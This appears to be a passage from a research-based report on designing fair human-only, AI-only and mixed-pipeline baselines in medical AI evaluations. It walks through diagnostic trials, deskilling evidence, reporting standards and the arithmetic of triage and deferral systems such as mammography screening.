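With references, the physicians scored 14 points higher, which cut the AI's lead by almost a quarter, to 47 points. The ban had exaggerated the AI's advantage, but most of it remained. The 47 points might understate the lead over physicians using ordinary references, if any in the study came across the published case online. The lead was smaller still on the emergency cases, at 33 points. The AI scored about the same on both sets of cases, so the gap narrowed mostly because the physicians did better.

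The description of the result changed as well. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) says that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, where the preprint had said four times. By then, other writers had already relied on the larger figure. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay that appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026, two months before the *Science* paper. Its authors argue that AI working alone may soon give better care than doctors who use AI, and the fourfold result is part of their evidence. (One of the four runs a medical AI company, and another has invested in it.)

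The new version's baseline still includes no specialists or teams. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston comparing the AI's assessments of real patients with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. That could provide a baseline from a working hospital.

### Judging the same cases with and without AI

The MAI-DxO study compared people with a machine. To measure what a tool adds to people's performance, medical researchers often use a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several readers, usually clinicians, judge the same cases with and without AI. The FDA's guidance on detection software treats this as the usual design. In its fully crossed form, every reader judges every case both ways, so 20 readers and 200 cases produce 8,000 judgments. This design compares each reader with themselves, so an unusually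 good reader can't make one side look better.

The drawback is that each reader sees each case twice. By the second session, they may have improved with practice, become tired of the task or remembered some cases.

Suppose readers truly score 70% unaided and 78% with AI, and practice adds three points to whichever session comes second. If everyone starts unaided, they score 70% unaided and 81% with AI, so the measured gain is 11 points. If everyone starts with AI, the scores are 73% and 78%, and the measured gain is five points. If half the readers start each way, the averages are 71.5% and 79.5%, which gives the true gain of eight points.

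Varying the order of the aided and unaided sessions works only if both orders have the same effect on the second session. A reader who saw the AI mark a small tumour last week may remember where it was, which raises the unaided score and hides part of the gain from the AI. Researchers leave a gap between the sessions, called a washout period, so that memories can fade. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. That may be enough for an ordinary chest X-ray, but a clinician could remember an unusual case for years.

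In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone and then, on the same day, reassessed them with a language model's suggestions. The study had no washout period, and no group worked with the suggestions first. Any improvement therefore combines the effect of the suggestions with the effect of a second look. The order may also have reduced the measured benefit of the suggestions, because people can be reluctant to abandon a diagnosis they have just written down. A comparison group that took a second look without suggestions would have helped to separate these effects.

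A fixed order makes more sense for a tool that clinicians will consult only after forming their own opinion, because using it always involves a second look. But the physicians also couldn't consult references before finishing the second round. Someone who suspects a rare disease would normally look it up, so the study measured the benefit of AI over thinking again, which is probably larger than its benefit over a search.

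A further problem is that the readers are only a sample. A hospital wants to know what the tool will do for its own clinicians, few of whom took part in the study. If the tool helps some readers much more than others, the average gain depends on who happened to volunteer. For a fully crossed study, the uncertainty is roughly

variance of the average gain = σ²(readers)/R + σ²(cases)/C + σ²(rest)/(R × C)

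where R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. The first σ² measures how much the gain varies between readers, the second how much it varies between cases, and the third everything else.

If a study has 10 readers and 200 cases, and the three standard deviations are 6, 30 and 40 percentage points, the terms are 3.6, 4.5 and 0.8, which add up to 8.9. The standard error is the square root of this, about 3.0 points, so a measured gain of five points has a 95% interval from about −1 to 11. An analyst who ignored the variation between readers would drop the first term and get an interval from 0.5 to 9.5. The study would then seem to have found a gain for readers in general, when it has shown one only for the ten it tested.

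Adding more cases can't solve this. Even with a million cases, a study with ten readers would have a standard error of 1.9 points, because the first term depends only on the number of readers. The FDA therefore wants the analysis to allow for variation among readers as well as cases.

The number of readers a study needs depends on the size of the effect. In *LungDiag*, nine respiratory physicians diagnosed 110 patient records with and without an AI system. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right. The best physician scored 0.541 alone, the AI scored 0.745, and the physicians with AI reached 0.834, which is synergy. An improvement that large would probably have appeared with a different nine physicians. If it had been only two or three hundredths, a hospital could have concluded very little from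 nine readers.

### When people lose practice

A washout period lets readers forget particular cases, but it doesn't restore skills they have lost by relying on AI every day. Clinicians who have used a tool for two years may do worse without it than they did before they had it. Researchers have documented such a decline among endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, according to Medical Economics.

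The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, then used it in some examinations but not in others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

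This before-and-after comparison has the weaknesses of historical controls, so it makes a loss of unaided performance plausible but doesn't establish the cause. Critics such as Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Endoscopists may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when working without the software, which would lower the unaided score just as much but might be easier to reverse.

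If the drop is real, the baseline depends on when researchers measure it. Imagine a hospital with the same unaided detection rates, 28.4% before adoption and 22.4% after, where endoscopists using AI find adenomas in 26% of patients. Aided detection is 3.6 percentage points higher than the unaided rate after adoption but 2.4 points lower than the rate before it. A multi-reader study that recruited only regular users of the software would measure only the 3.6-point gain.

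A hospital that has not yet bought the software should use the earlier rate, because its endoscopists would keep their current skill. A hospital that already uses the software and is thinking of switching it off should start from the later rate and allow for some recovery as its endoscopists get back into practice. Hospitals can also use the later rate in planning, to estimate the care patients would get on a day when the software failed.

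### Sampling, instructions and reporting

An evaluator can judge a human score only if the researchers say how they obtained it, and many don't. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people it came from. Only one stated a time limit, and only one stated the display resolution.

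In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons with AI. They recommend that researchers first define the population the baseline should represent, then recruit enough people from it. A score from a few available colleagues does not show how well people in general perform. People and models should answer the same questions under comparable instructions, and the report should describe the participants, the procedure and the uncertainty in the result.

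People and models can receive different instructions, as long as neither loses points for misunderstanding the task. A model may need to know the exact answer format, and a person may need a few practice questions to learn the software. For questions about images, Kang and colleagues suggest showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they like, because that is closest to how researchers test models. Where fine detail matters, researchers should either let people zoom in or report that the display limited their scores.

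*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology. Its checklist for human baselines covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Under the standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and provide another point of reference, such as expert judgment or the scores of earlier models.

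Good reporting doesn't make a baseline fair. The MAI-DxO preprint reported the number of physicians, their experience, their time per case and the ban on references, but its baseline still didn't resemble the care most patients get. Because Nori and colleagues disclosed the ban, readers could object to it, and the *Science* version included physicians who were allowed to use references.

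## What counts as a fair AI-only baseline?

Test scores can be misleading for AI systems too, usually by overstating how well they would perform in use. In a typical study, a researcher pastes a finished description of each case into a model, adds a carefully written prompt and grades the answer. This measures how well the model does with prepared inputs, but an AI-only pipeline that a hospital could use would also have to gather the facts of each case and return an answer every time.

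Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of patients correctly from summaries that doctors have written. A clinic without doctors would have no such summaries, so it couldn't expect the same accuracy. The doctors asked the questions, chose the examinations and left out what seemed irrelevant, and the model's score depends partly on that work.

### Five requirements

An AI-only baseline is fair if it meets five requirements. The AI gets the same information as the people in the other arms of the study. The inputs look as they would in practice. The researchers set any threshold using data separate from the test cases. They count every case, including those the system fails to answer. They also report the exact model version and prompt.

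Changing only the inputs can nearly halve an AI's score. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested RaDaR, a model that suggests five possible diseases for each patient. Its suggestions included the right disease in 66.9% of cases when it had full records from a Beijing hospital, but in only 35.1% when it had just a list of symptoms and signs taken from those records. A study that gave physicians the full records and the AI only the list would badly understate what the AI could do alone.

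Giving the AI and the people the same text can be unfair to the people. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested only text in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and they note that clinicians also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient seems. Identical text works for testing whether people or the AI reason better from a written case, but to choose between pipelines, it makes more sense to start each one with the same patients and let it collect the information it normally would.

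In one of the more realistic tests of inputs, Brodeur and colleagues also gave OpenAI's model o1 the unedited records of 76 emergency patients in Boston and compared its lists of possible diagnoses with those of two experienced physicians who read the same records. At triage, when the patient has just arrived, o1 named the right or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, and the physicians did so in 55.3% and 50.0%. By admission to a ward, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

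That is good evidence about inputs, but nurses and doctors still produced the records, and the later ones reflected an emergency physician's examination. The output was a second-opinion list of diagnoses, not a decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected for this reason to a press release about "emergency room decisions". An AI-only emergency department would also have to decide whom to treat first and whom to send home.

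A researcher who tries several thresholds on the test cases and reports the best result will usually overstate the AI's accuracy. If five thresholds all have a true accuracy of 80%, each accuracy measured on 200 test cases has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the five scores were independent, the best would average about 83%. Scores from the same cases are correlated, so the real bias is smaller but still upward.

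Researchers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one set of cases and testing it on another. The first set should resemble current work. For example, the breast-screening system that Kelly and colleagues tested used a threshold chosen from 2016 data and flagged far too many women in 2023. The same rule applies to prompts, because rewriting a prompt until the model does well on the test cases tunes the system to those cases.

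Leaving out unanswered cases can inflate a score much more. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches medical texts before a language model answers a dermatology question. They scored it only on the 2,207 of 4,855 questions for which it found enough evidence within three rounds of searching. GPT-5 answered 93.0% of those questions correctly with CORA and 92.7% without it.

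The restriction suited their purpose, because both systems were tested on the same questions. But 93.0% isn't an AI-only pipeline's score on the whole set. If the other 2,648 questions counted as wrong, the score would be about 42%. The actual score would depend on what the pipeline did when it ran out of evidence. It could let the model guess, and somebody would then have to score the guesses. It could also pass the question to a person, but then it would no longer be AI-only.

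The report has to name the model it calls "AI alone". In the same study, five models without the search scored from 76.9% (Gemma 3) to 92.7% (GPT-5) on those 2,207 questions. Brodeur and colleagues' preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, and gives the release date of the version used. It reuses prompts from earlier studies of GPT-4, so most of the difference between the two models' results should come from the models. Answers also vary between runs. On one set of cases, the preprint reported a median of 86% from one answer per case, and the final paper reported 89% from three.

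### GPT-4 and the physicians

One influential AI-only score was a side result of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The study gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal resources, such as search engines and medical reference sites, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

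Goh and colleagues then gave the cases to GPT-4 by itself, and its median score was 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without GPT-4, with a 95% interval from 2 to 30. The interval runs from a negligible advantage to a very large one because the researchers ran the model three times on each of six cases and treated the 18 answers as one participant's.

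The AI-only arm and the physicians worked from the same written cases, which makes the comparison fairer than many. The cases had never been public, so the model couldn't have memorised them. But the history, examination and first test results were already written up, and the researchers had left out the simplest and rarest cases. The researchers also wrote and refined the model's prompt, while the physicians wrote their own. This is realistic for an AI-only pipeline, because a hospital that automated diagnosis would use an expert's prompt. But the gap between the physicians and GPT-4 alone includes whatever the physicians lost through weaker prompts.

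Many of the same researchers then tested treatment decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). They recruited 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024 and revealed each of five cases in stages, as a doctor would learn about a patient. Physicians averaged 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, close to the average for physicians who used it, but the interval for that difference runs from 9 points higher for GPT-4 alone to 7 points lower.

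GPT-4 helped physicians in one trial but did not clearly help them in the other, and neither trial can explain the difference. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, lists possible reasons: differences in the task, the available information, the scoring and how physicians interacted with the model.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave the same six diagnostic cases to 70 clinicians. They used a long prompt to make GPT-4 analyse each case separately from the clinician, then list where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it after giving their own answer. The 75% baseline was the second group's average before they saw the AI's analysis.

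For the AI-only score, Everett and colleagues took 30 of the model's opening answers from the group that saw the AI first. This was a good choice because a score from the other group would partly have measured the clinicians' performance. In that group, the model received the clinician's answer along with the case and tended to copy it despite instructions to ignore it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time in that group and 3% in the AI-first group.

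The abstract gives the AI-only score as 90%, and the results section gives it as 87%. The first seems to be the median (89.5%) and the second the mean. Since the clinicians' scores are means, 87% is the better comparison, and it puts the AI-first pipeline two points behind the AI alone instead of five. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI was prompted to list seven next steps in no particular order, while clinicians gave three, so the graders used the AI's first three. This put the AI at a disadvantage, and it might have scored higher with a prompt written for working alone.

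In the most recent trial, the AI system alone was no more accurate than physicians working without it. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Johannes Knitza and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. The top diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% without it, and the tool alone also scored 33.3%. Physicians using the tool finished in less than half the time. A system that always got one case right and the other two wrong would score 33.3%, so a result from three cases reveals little about accuracy in rheumatology in general.

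Knitza also worked on *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which the mixed pipeline did best. In it, 68 medical students worked through three cases. Students with GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for the model alone. The AI-only score came from the students' own sessions, in which they had to enter a standard prompt and the complete case, so the AI-only and mixed pipelines had nearly the same inputs.

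The synergy depends on one patient. Over the 102 sessions, the model's first suggestion was right 73 times and the students' final answer 79 times. For a young woman with rheumatoid arthritis, the model was right in only six of 34 sessions, while 25 students had the right answer before they saw its suggestion and 18 had it at the end. In the other two cases, the model was right in 67 of 68 sessions and the students' final answer in 61.

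The table puts the trials side by side. The rows use different cases and scoring rules, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

| Trial | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, 92 physicians, GPT-4 (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians, customised GPT-4 (2026) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
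| Rheumatology, 68 students, GPT-4o (2026) | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| Rheumatology, 82 physicians, Prof. Valmed (2026) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Help from AI usually raised scores, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the wider literature, though it warns of publication bias and large differences between models and types of case. Whether people with AI do worse than the AI alone is much less certain. None of these trials used more than six cases, and running the model more times on the same cases doesn't show how it would do on others.

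### When the patient has to describe the case

The physicians could copy a complete case into the chat window. A member of the public who feels ill has no written case to copy, so an AI-only score based on complete cases can be far too high.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants had to choose the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots (running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024) or to a control group that could use their usual sources at home, mostly search engines and the NHS website.

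The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had a language model play the patient in a further set of conversations:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the level of care about as well as chatbot users did, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

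The 94.9 and 34.5 figures come from different inputs, so the 60-point difference between them does not show how much of the models' ability people wasted. A model working alone was given the whole scenario, including the patient's history and habits. In the conversations, the participant had the scenario and the model received only what the participant typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In nine of those, the participant never added any symptoms.

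One missing detail can change the advice a model gives. Two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model correctly recommended emergency care to the one who also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Each comparison therefore measures something different. The models' scores on the full scenarios show that they could usually name a relevant condition when given a properly written case. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group shows the effect of giving people these chatbots instead of their usual sources, and it is the strongest evidence in the study because participants were assigned at random. The drop from models alone to chatbot users shows that good performance on written cases doesn't carry over to conversations.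 It can't show how much better patients would do if they always followed the chatbot's advice, because that advice would be based on the conversation rather than on a full written case.

That chatbot did considerably worse than the one given the full scenario. The three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of real conversations, about 69% on average. So roughly 26 of the 60 points were lost before the participant had a correct suggestion to accept, and the rest were lost between the model's suggestions and the participant's final answer.

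Even 69% is too generous for an AI-only pipeline. It counts a conversation as a success if a relevant condition came up anywhere, and only 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were right. A pipeline that acted on the chatbot's output would have to pick one. (The scoring of final answers was lenient in the same way. One relevant condition was enough, however many wrong ones came with it, which favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.)

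Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because the models failed to respond in time. Replacing them is sensible in an experiment about the quality of advice, but for a patient at home, a chatbot that doesn't respond has failed.

In Bean and colleagues' study, simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores for each scenario were at most weakly related to those of real users. To measure a patient-facing AI-only pipeline, researchers therefore need real people to describe the symptoms and should score the system's final recommendation. A system that asked better questions, as a doctor does, could close part of the gap without any change in its medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues think newer models would probably do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit.

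### How quickly an AI-only score goes out of date

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the cases from both of the earlier GPT-4 trials. On the five treatment cases, GPT-4 had a median score of 42%, and o1-preview scored 89%. The estimated difference was 41 points (95% interval 29 to 53). o1-preview came out in September 2024, less than a year after the trial of GPT-4 began. On the six diagnostic cases, the median rose only from 92% to 97%, but it had little room to rise.

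Physicians' scores changed much less. On those diagnostic cases, physicians without AI had a median score of 74% in late 2023, and a different group averaged 75% about a year later. Human baselines do drift, as the evidence on deskilling suggests, but a hospital can replace a model in an afternoon, much faster than it could retrain all its doctors. A provider may also update a model without any action by the hospital.

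The jump to 89% probably overstates the improvement in medical judgment. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd points out that the marking scheme gave points for each good suggestion and mostly did not deduct them for useless or wrong ones, so a model that lists everything does well. The original trial provides some support for this, since the gain from GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7 after the researchers adjusted for answer length. The blogger also objects that the physicians' scores came from an earlier study with different graders. But GPT-4 scored only 42% under the same marking scheme, so the scheme can explain o1-preview's lead over GPT-4 only if o1-preview wrote much longer lists or was graded more generously.

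A newer model's AI-only score can also mislead when it is compared with the scores of people who used an older model. The physicians who used GPT-4 had a median of 41% on the treatment cases, 48 points below o1-preview's. They didn't have o1-preview, so the gap doesn't show that they made its performance worse. GPT-4 alone scored almost the same as the physicians who used it. The 48-point gap is relevant to a hospital that still uses GPT-4 and is considering using a newer model by itself. Measuring what people add to or take away from o1-preview requires testing people with it, which Brodeur and colleagues didn't do. They note that OpenAI had already superseded o1-preview by the time their paper appeared.

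An organisation should measure the AI-only baseline again whenever the model, prompt, threshold, form of the inputs or mix of cases changes, and shortly before any decision that depends on it. This is much cheaper than repeating the human arm because it needs no new participants. The organisation can keep a private set of cases with their original inputs and run each new version on them. If people grade the answers, they should grade those from the old and new versions together, without knowing which is which, so that a change in their standards isn't mistaken for an improvement in the AI.

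### A score for a pipeline nobody would use

An AI-only baseline is useful even to a hospital that would never let a model diagnose patients alone, because it can show that a mixed pipeline is failing to use some of what the AI offers.

Without AI-only scores, the trials with GPT-4 and Prof. Valmed would look like the same failure. In both, physicians with the AI scored about the same as physicians without it. But GPT-4 alone did much better than either group, so physicians could probably have gained from help in using it. Prof. Valmed alone did no better than the physicians, so such help would probably have achieved little unless the AI did well on the cases they got wrong.

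Everett and colleagues say the first result prompted them to redesign how clinicians work with GPT-4. Clinicians using their version outscored the earlier physicians, who had used ordinary GPT-4, on the same cases. GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials, so the researchers credit the redesign. That is plausible but not certain, because the two trials had different participants. Only 8% in the later trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one, by the researchers' count.

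An AI-only score doesn't show why a mixture falls short. As Sánchez notes, the 2024 trial didn't test whether physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or rejected good advice. The score also has to be based on inputs the mixture could have. Better training in when to trust a chatbot would not have brought Bean and colleagues' participants to 94.9%, because the chatbots in the conversations lacked much of the information.

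Case-by-case records can show where a mixed pipeline loses accuracy relative to the AI alone. In the second part of Chanda and colleagues' study, 46 dermatology physicians answered 736 questions in total, first alone and then with CORA's answer and sources shown to them. This version of CORA used the model Llama 4 Scout. The physicians were right 521 times alone (70.8%) and 608 times with CORA (82.6%). The counts in the paper imply that CORA's own answers were right 644 times (87.5%), 36 more than the physicians' answers with CORA.

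In 61 cases, a physician started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one. In another six, a physician abandoned a right answer that CORA also gave. These 67 losses were partly offset by 31 cases in which a physician kept a right answer when CORA was wrong, which leaves the shortfall of 36. If physicians always followed CORA, they would recover the 67 answers but lose the 31.

The upper limit is also higher than the AI's score. The physician working alone, CORA, or both were right on 692 of the 736 questions (94%). To get closer to that figure, physicians would have to get better at telling CORA's right answers from its wrong ones, and its sources did not reliably help. When CORA was wrong but a physician thought a source supported it, the physician gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

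## How should a pipeline that divides cases between people and a machine be scored?

In triage, software decides the cases that look easy or safe and refers the rest to people. Deferral is similar, but developers often train the software to hand over the cases where a person is more likely to be right. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method in which the software scores how much each case needs a person, and developers set a threshold on that score to get the coverage (the share of cases the software decides) they want.

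The accuracy of the whole pipeline is a weighted average of its two parts:

accuracy = coverage × machine accuracy on the cases it decides + (1 − coverage) × human accuracy on the referred cases

Suppose the machine decides 600 of 1,000 cases and gets 98% of them right, while people decide the other 400 and get 72% right. The pipeline's accuracy is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 72% = 87.6%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how people would have done on all 1,000 cases. Suppose also that people would have got 97.5% of the machine's cases right, because those cases are easy, and that the machine would have got only 60% right of the 400 cases that people decided.

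| | The machine's 600 cases | The 400 referred cases | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided pipeline | 588 right (98%) | 288 right (72%) | 876 right (87.6%) |
| People alone | 585 right (97.5%) | 288 right (72%) | 873 right (87.3%) |
| Machine alone | 588 right (98%) | 240 right (60%) | 828 right (82.8%) |

The divided pipeline gets three more cases right than people alone, a gain of 0.3 percentage points. A vendor could misleadingly advertise a gain of nearly 11 points by comparing the machine's 98% on easy cases with the people's 87.3% on all cases. A manager who saw staff accuracy fall from 87.3% to 72% after the software arrived might wrongly conclude that the staff had got worse, when they had only stopped seeing easy cases.

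To avoid both mistakes, an evaluator should compare people and the machine on the same subset of cases. The pipeline's gain over people alone comes entirely from the cases the machine decides and equals 0.6 × (98 − 97.5) = 0.3 points. Its gain over the AI alone comes entirely from the referred cases and equals 0.4 × (72 − 60) = 4.8 points.

Palomba and colleagues prove the second relation and apply it to real data. In one test, a model sorted photographs into ten categories, such as cats and ships, and referred about 10% of them to people. People were about 26 percentage points more accurate than the model on the referred photographs, but there were so few of these that the whole pipeline was less than three points more accurate than the model alone. With photographs of galaxies, people were less accurate than the model on the referred cases whenever coverage was below 70%, so referring those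 cases made the pipeline less accurate than the model alone.

### When people see only the referred cases

The pipeline's 0.3-point gain in this example depends on people getting 72% of the hard cases right whether or not they also see the easy ones. If their accuracy on the 400 referred cases fell to 71%, the pipeline would get 872 cases right, one fewer than people alone. If it rose to 75%, perhaps because they had more time for each case, the gain would be 1.5 points.

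Radiologists' behaviour seems to depend on the mix of cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, took 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy ones. When other radiologists read this set without AI, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer but cleared only 67% of the healthy ones.

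The researchers had not told the readers how common cancer was in the list, and suspect that the readers gradually noticed and became more willing to recall patients. Some of the difference may come from the change of readers, and from the second group having no earlier images or patient histories. Triage would also rarely produce a list in which half the cases are cancers, but the shift is so large that a smaller one seems likely in practice.

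Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found a shift in the other direction. They asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies, all referred by a deferral system, as smooth or not smooth. When half the galaxies were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, the figure was only 62%, although the pictures came from the same pool.

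Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided sets, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. The participants were amateurs who received no feedback, so the result may not apply to radiologists.

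In the Swedish study, people got better at recognising the category that had become more common, but in the galaxy study they got worse at it. An evaluator therefore can't use a standard adjustment and has to measure human accuracy on the referred cases, in the mix that people will receive. That mix can be very different from the original. When Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays at 90% coverage, the software referred about a tenth of all the images but between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung, the rarer category.

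### How accuracy changes with coverage

As coverage rises, the machine has to take harder cases. In the running example, suppose the machine also takes 200 of the 400 referred cases. It gets 68% of them right, where people would have got 80%. The machine now decides 800 cases and gets 724 right, or 90.5%. People get 128 of the remaining 200 right. The whole pipeline is therefore 85.2% accurate, compared with 87.3% for people alone, even though the machine's accuracy on its own cases is above 87.3%. Raising coverage improves accuracy only if the machine does better than people on the additional cases.

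*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the risk-coverage curve as a common way to assess such systems. The curve plots the machine's error rate on the cases it keeps, here 2% at 60% coverage and 9.5% at 80%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that an average over this curve gives too much weight to mistakes the machine makes with high confidence. If the machine is wrong only about the case it is surest of, its error rate is 100% at a coverage of one case and still 10% at ten cases. The paper proposes counting the machine's errors as a share of all cases instead, so that one mistake in 1,000 cases always counts as 0.1%. Either curve can help a developer choose between two models, but neither includes people's errors on the referred cases, so neither shows whether the pipeline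 beats its baselines.

To score such a pipeline, a study has to calculate the results of the whole pipeline at several thresholds. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) did this with past German mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. In their simulation, software cleared examinations it classified as normal with high confidence and flagged a small group it classified as suspicious with high confidence. For the rest, they used the recorded decision of a single radiologist. The table shows their results for 82,851 examinations from two sites that had not supplied training data. The threshold for clearing an examination varies, while the threshold for flagging one stays at its strictest setting.

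| Share of examinations correctly cleared by software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None (one radiologist alone) | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 44.5% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| 53.1% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| 63.0% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| AI decides every case | 84.6% | 91.3% |

The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist, but three of the four mixtures scored higher than either on both measures. They could do so because the AI was more accurate than the radiologist on the examinations it was confident about. As the AI cleared more examinations, specificity rose but sensitivity fell. When it cleared 73.8% of them, sensitivity was slightly below the radiologist's, though the difference could be due to chance.

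These figures are limited evidence about a screening programme. The data included only cancers found through the original double reading, so double reading would have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The baseline is one radiologist, while German programmes use two. The simulation assumed that radiologists would decide the referred cases exactly as they had before. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study.

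### The AITIC trial

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested triage on current patients, with radiologists reading the referred cases. It included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who came for screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the fullest account of the numbers.

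The trial had a paired design. In the standard strategy, two radiologists independently read each woman's examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara 1.7 scored the same examination from 1 to 10. The software classified examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and no radiologist read them in this strategy. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The software cleared 19,917 examinations, a coverage of 63.6%, and referred the other 11,384 to the radiologists.

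| | Standard double reading | AI strategy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 | −39,834 (−63.6%) |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 | +30 (+15.2%) |
| Women recalled (approximate) | 1,501 | 1,723 | +222 (+14.8%) |
| False alarms (approximate) | 1,303 | 1,495 | +192 |

The last two rows follow from the number of cancers and the share of recalled women who had cancer, which was about 13.2% under both strategies.

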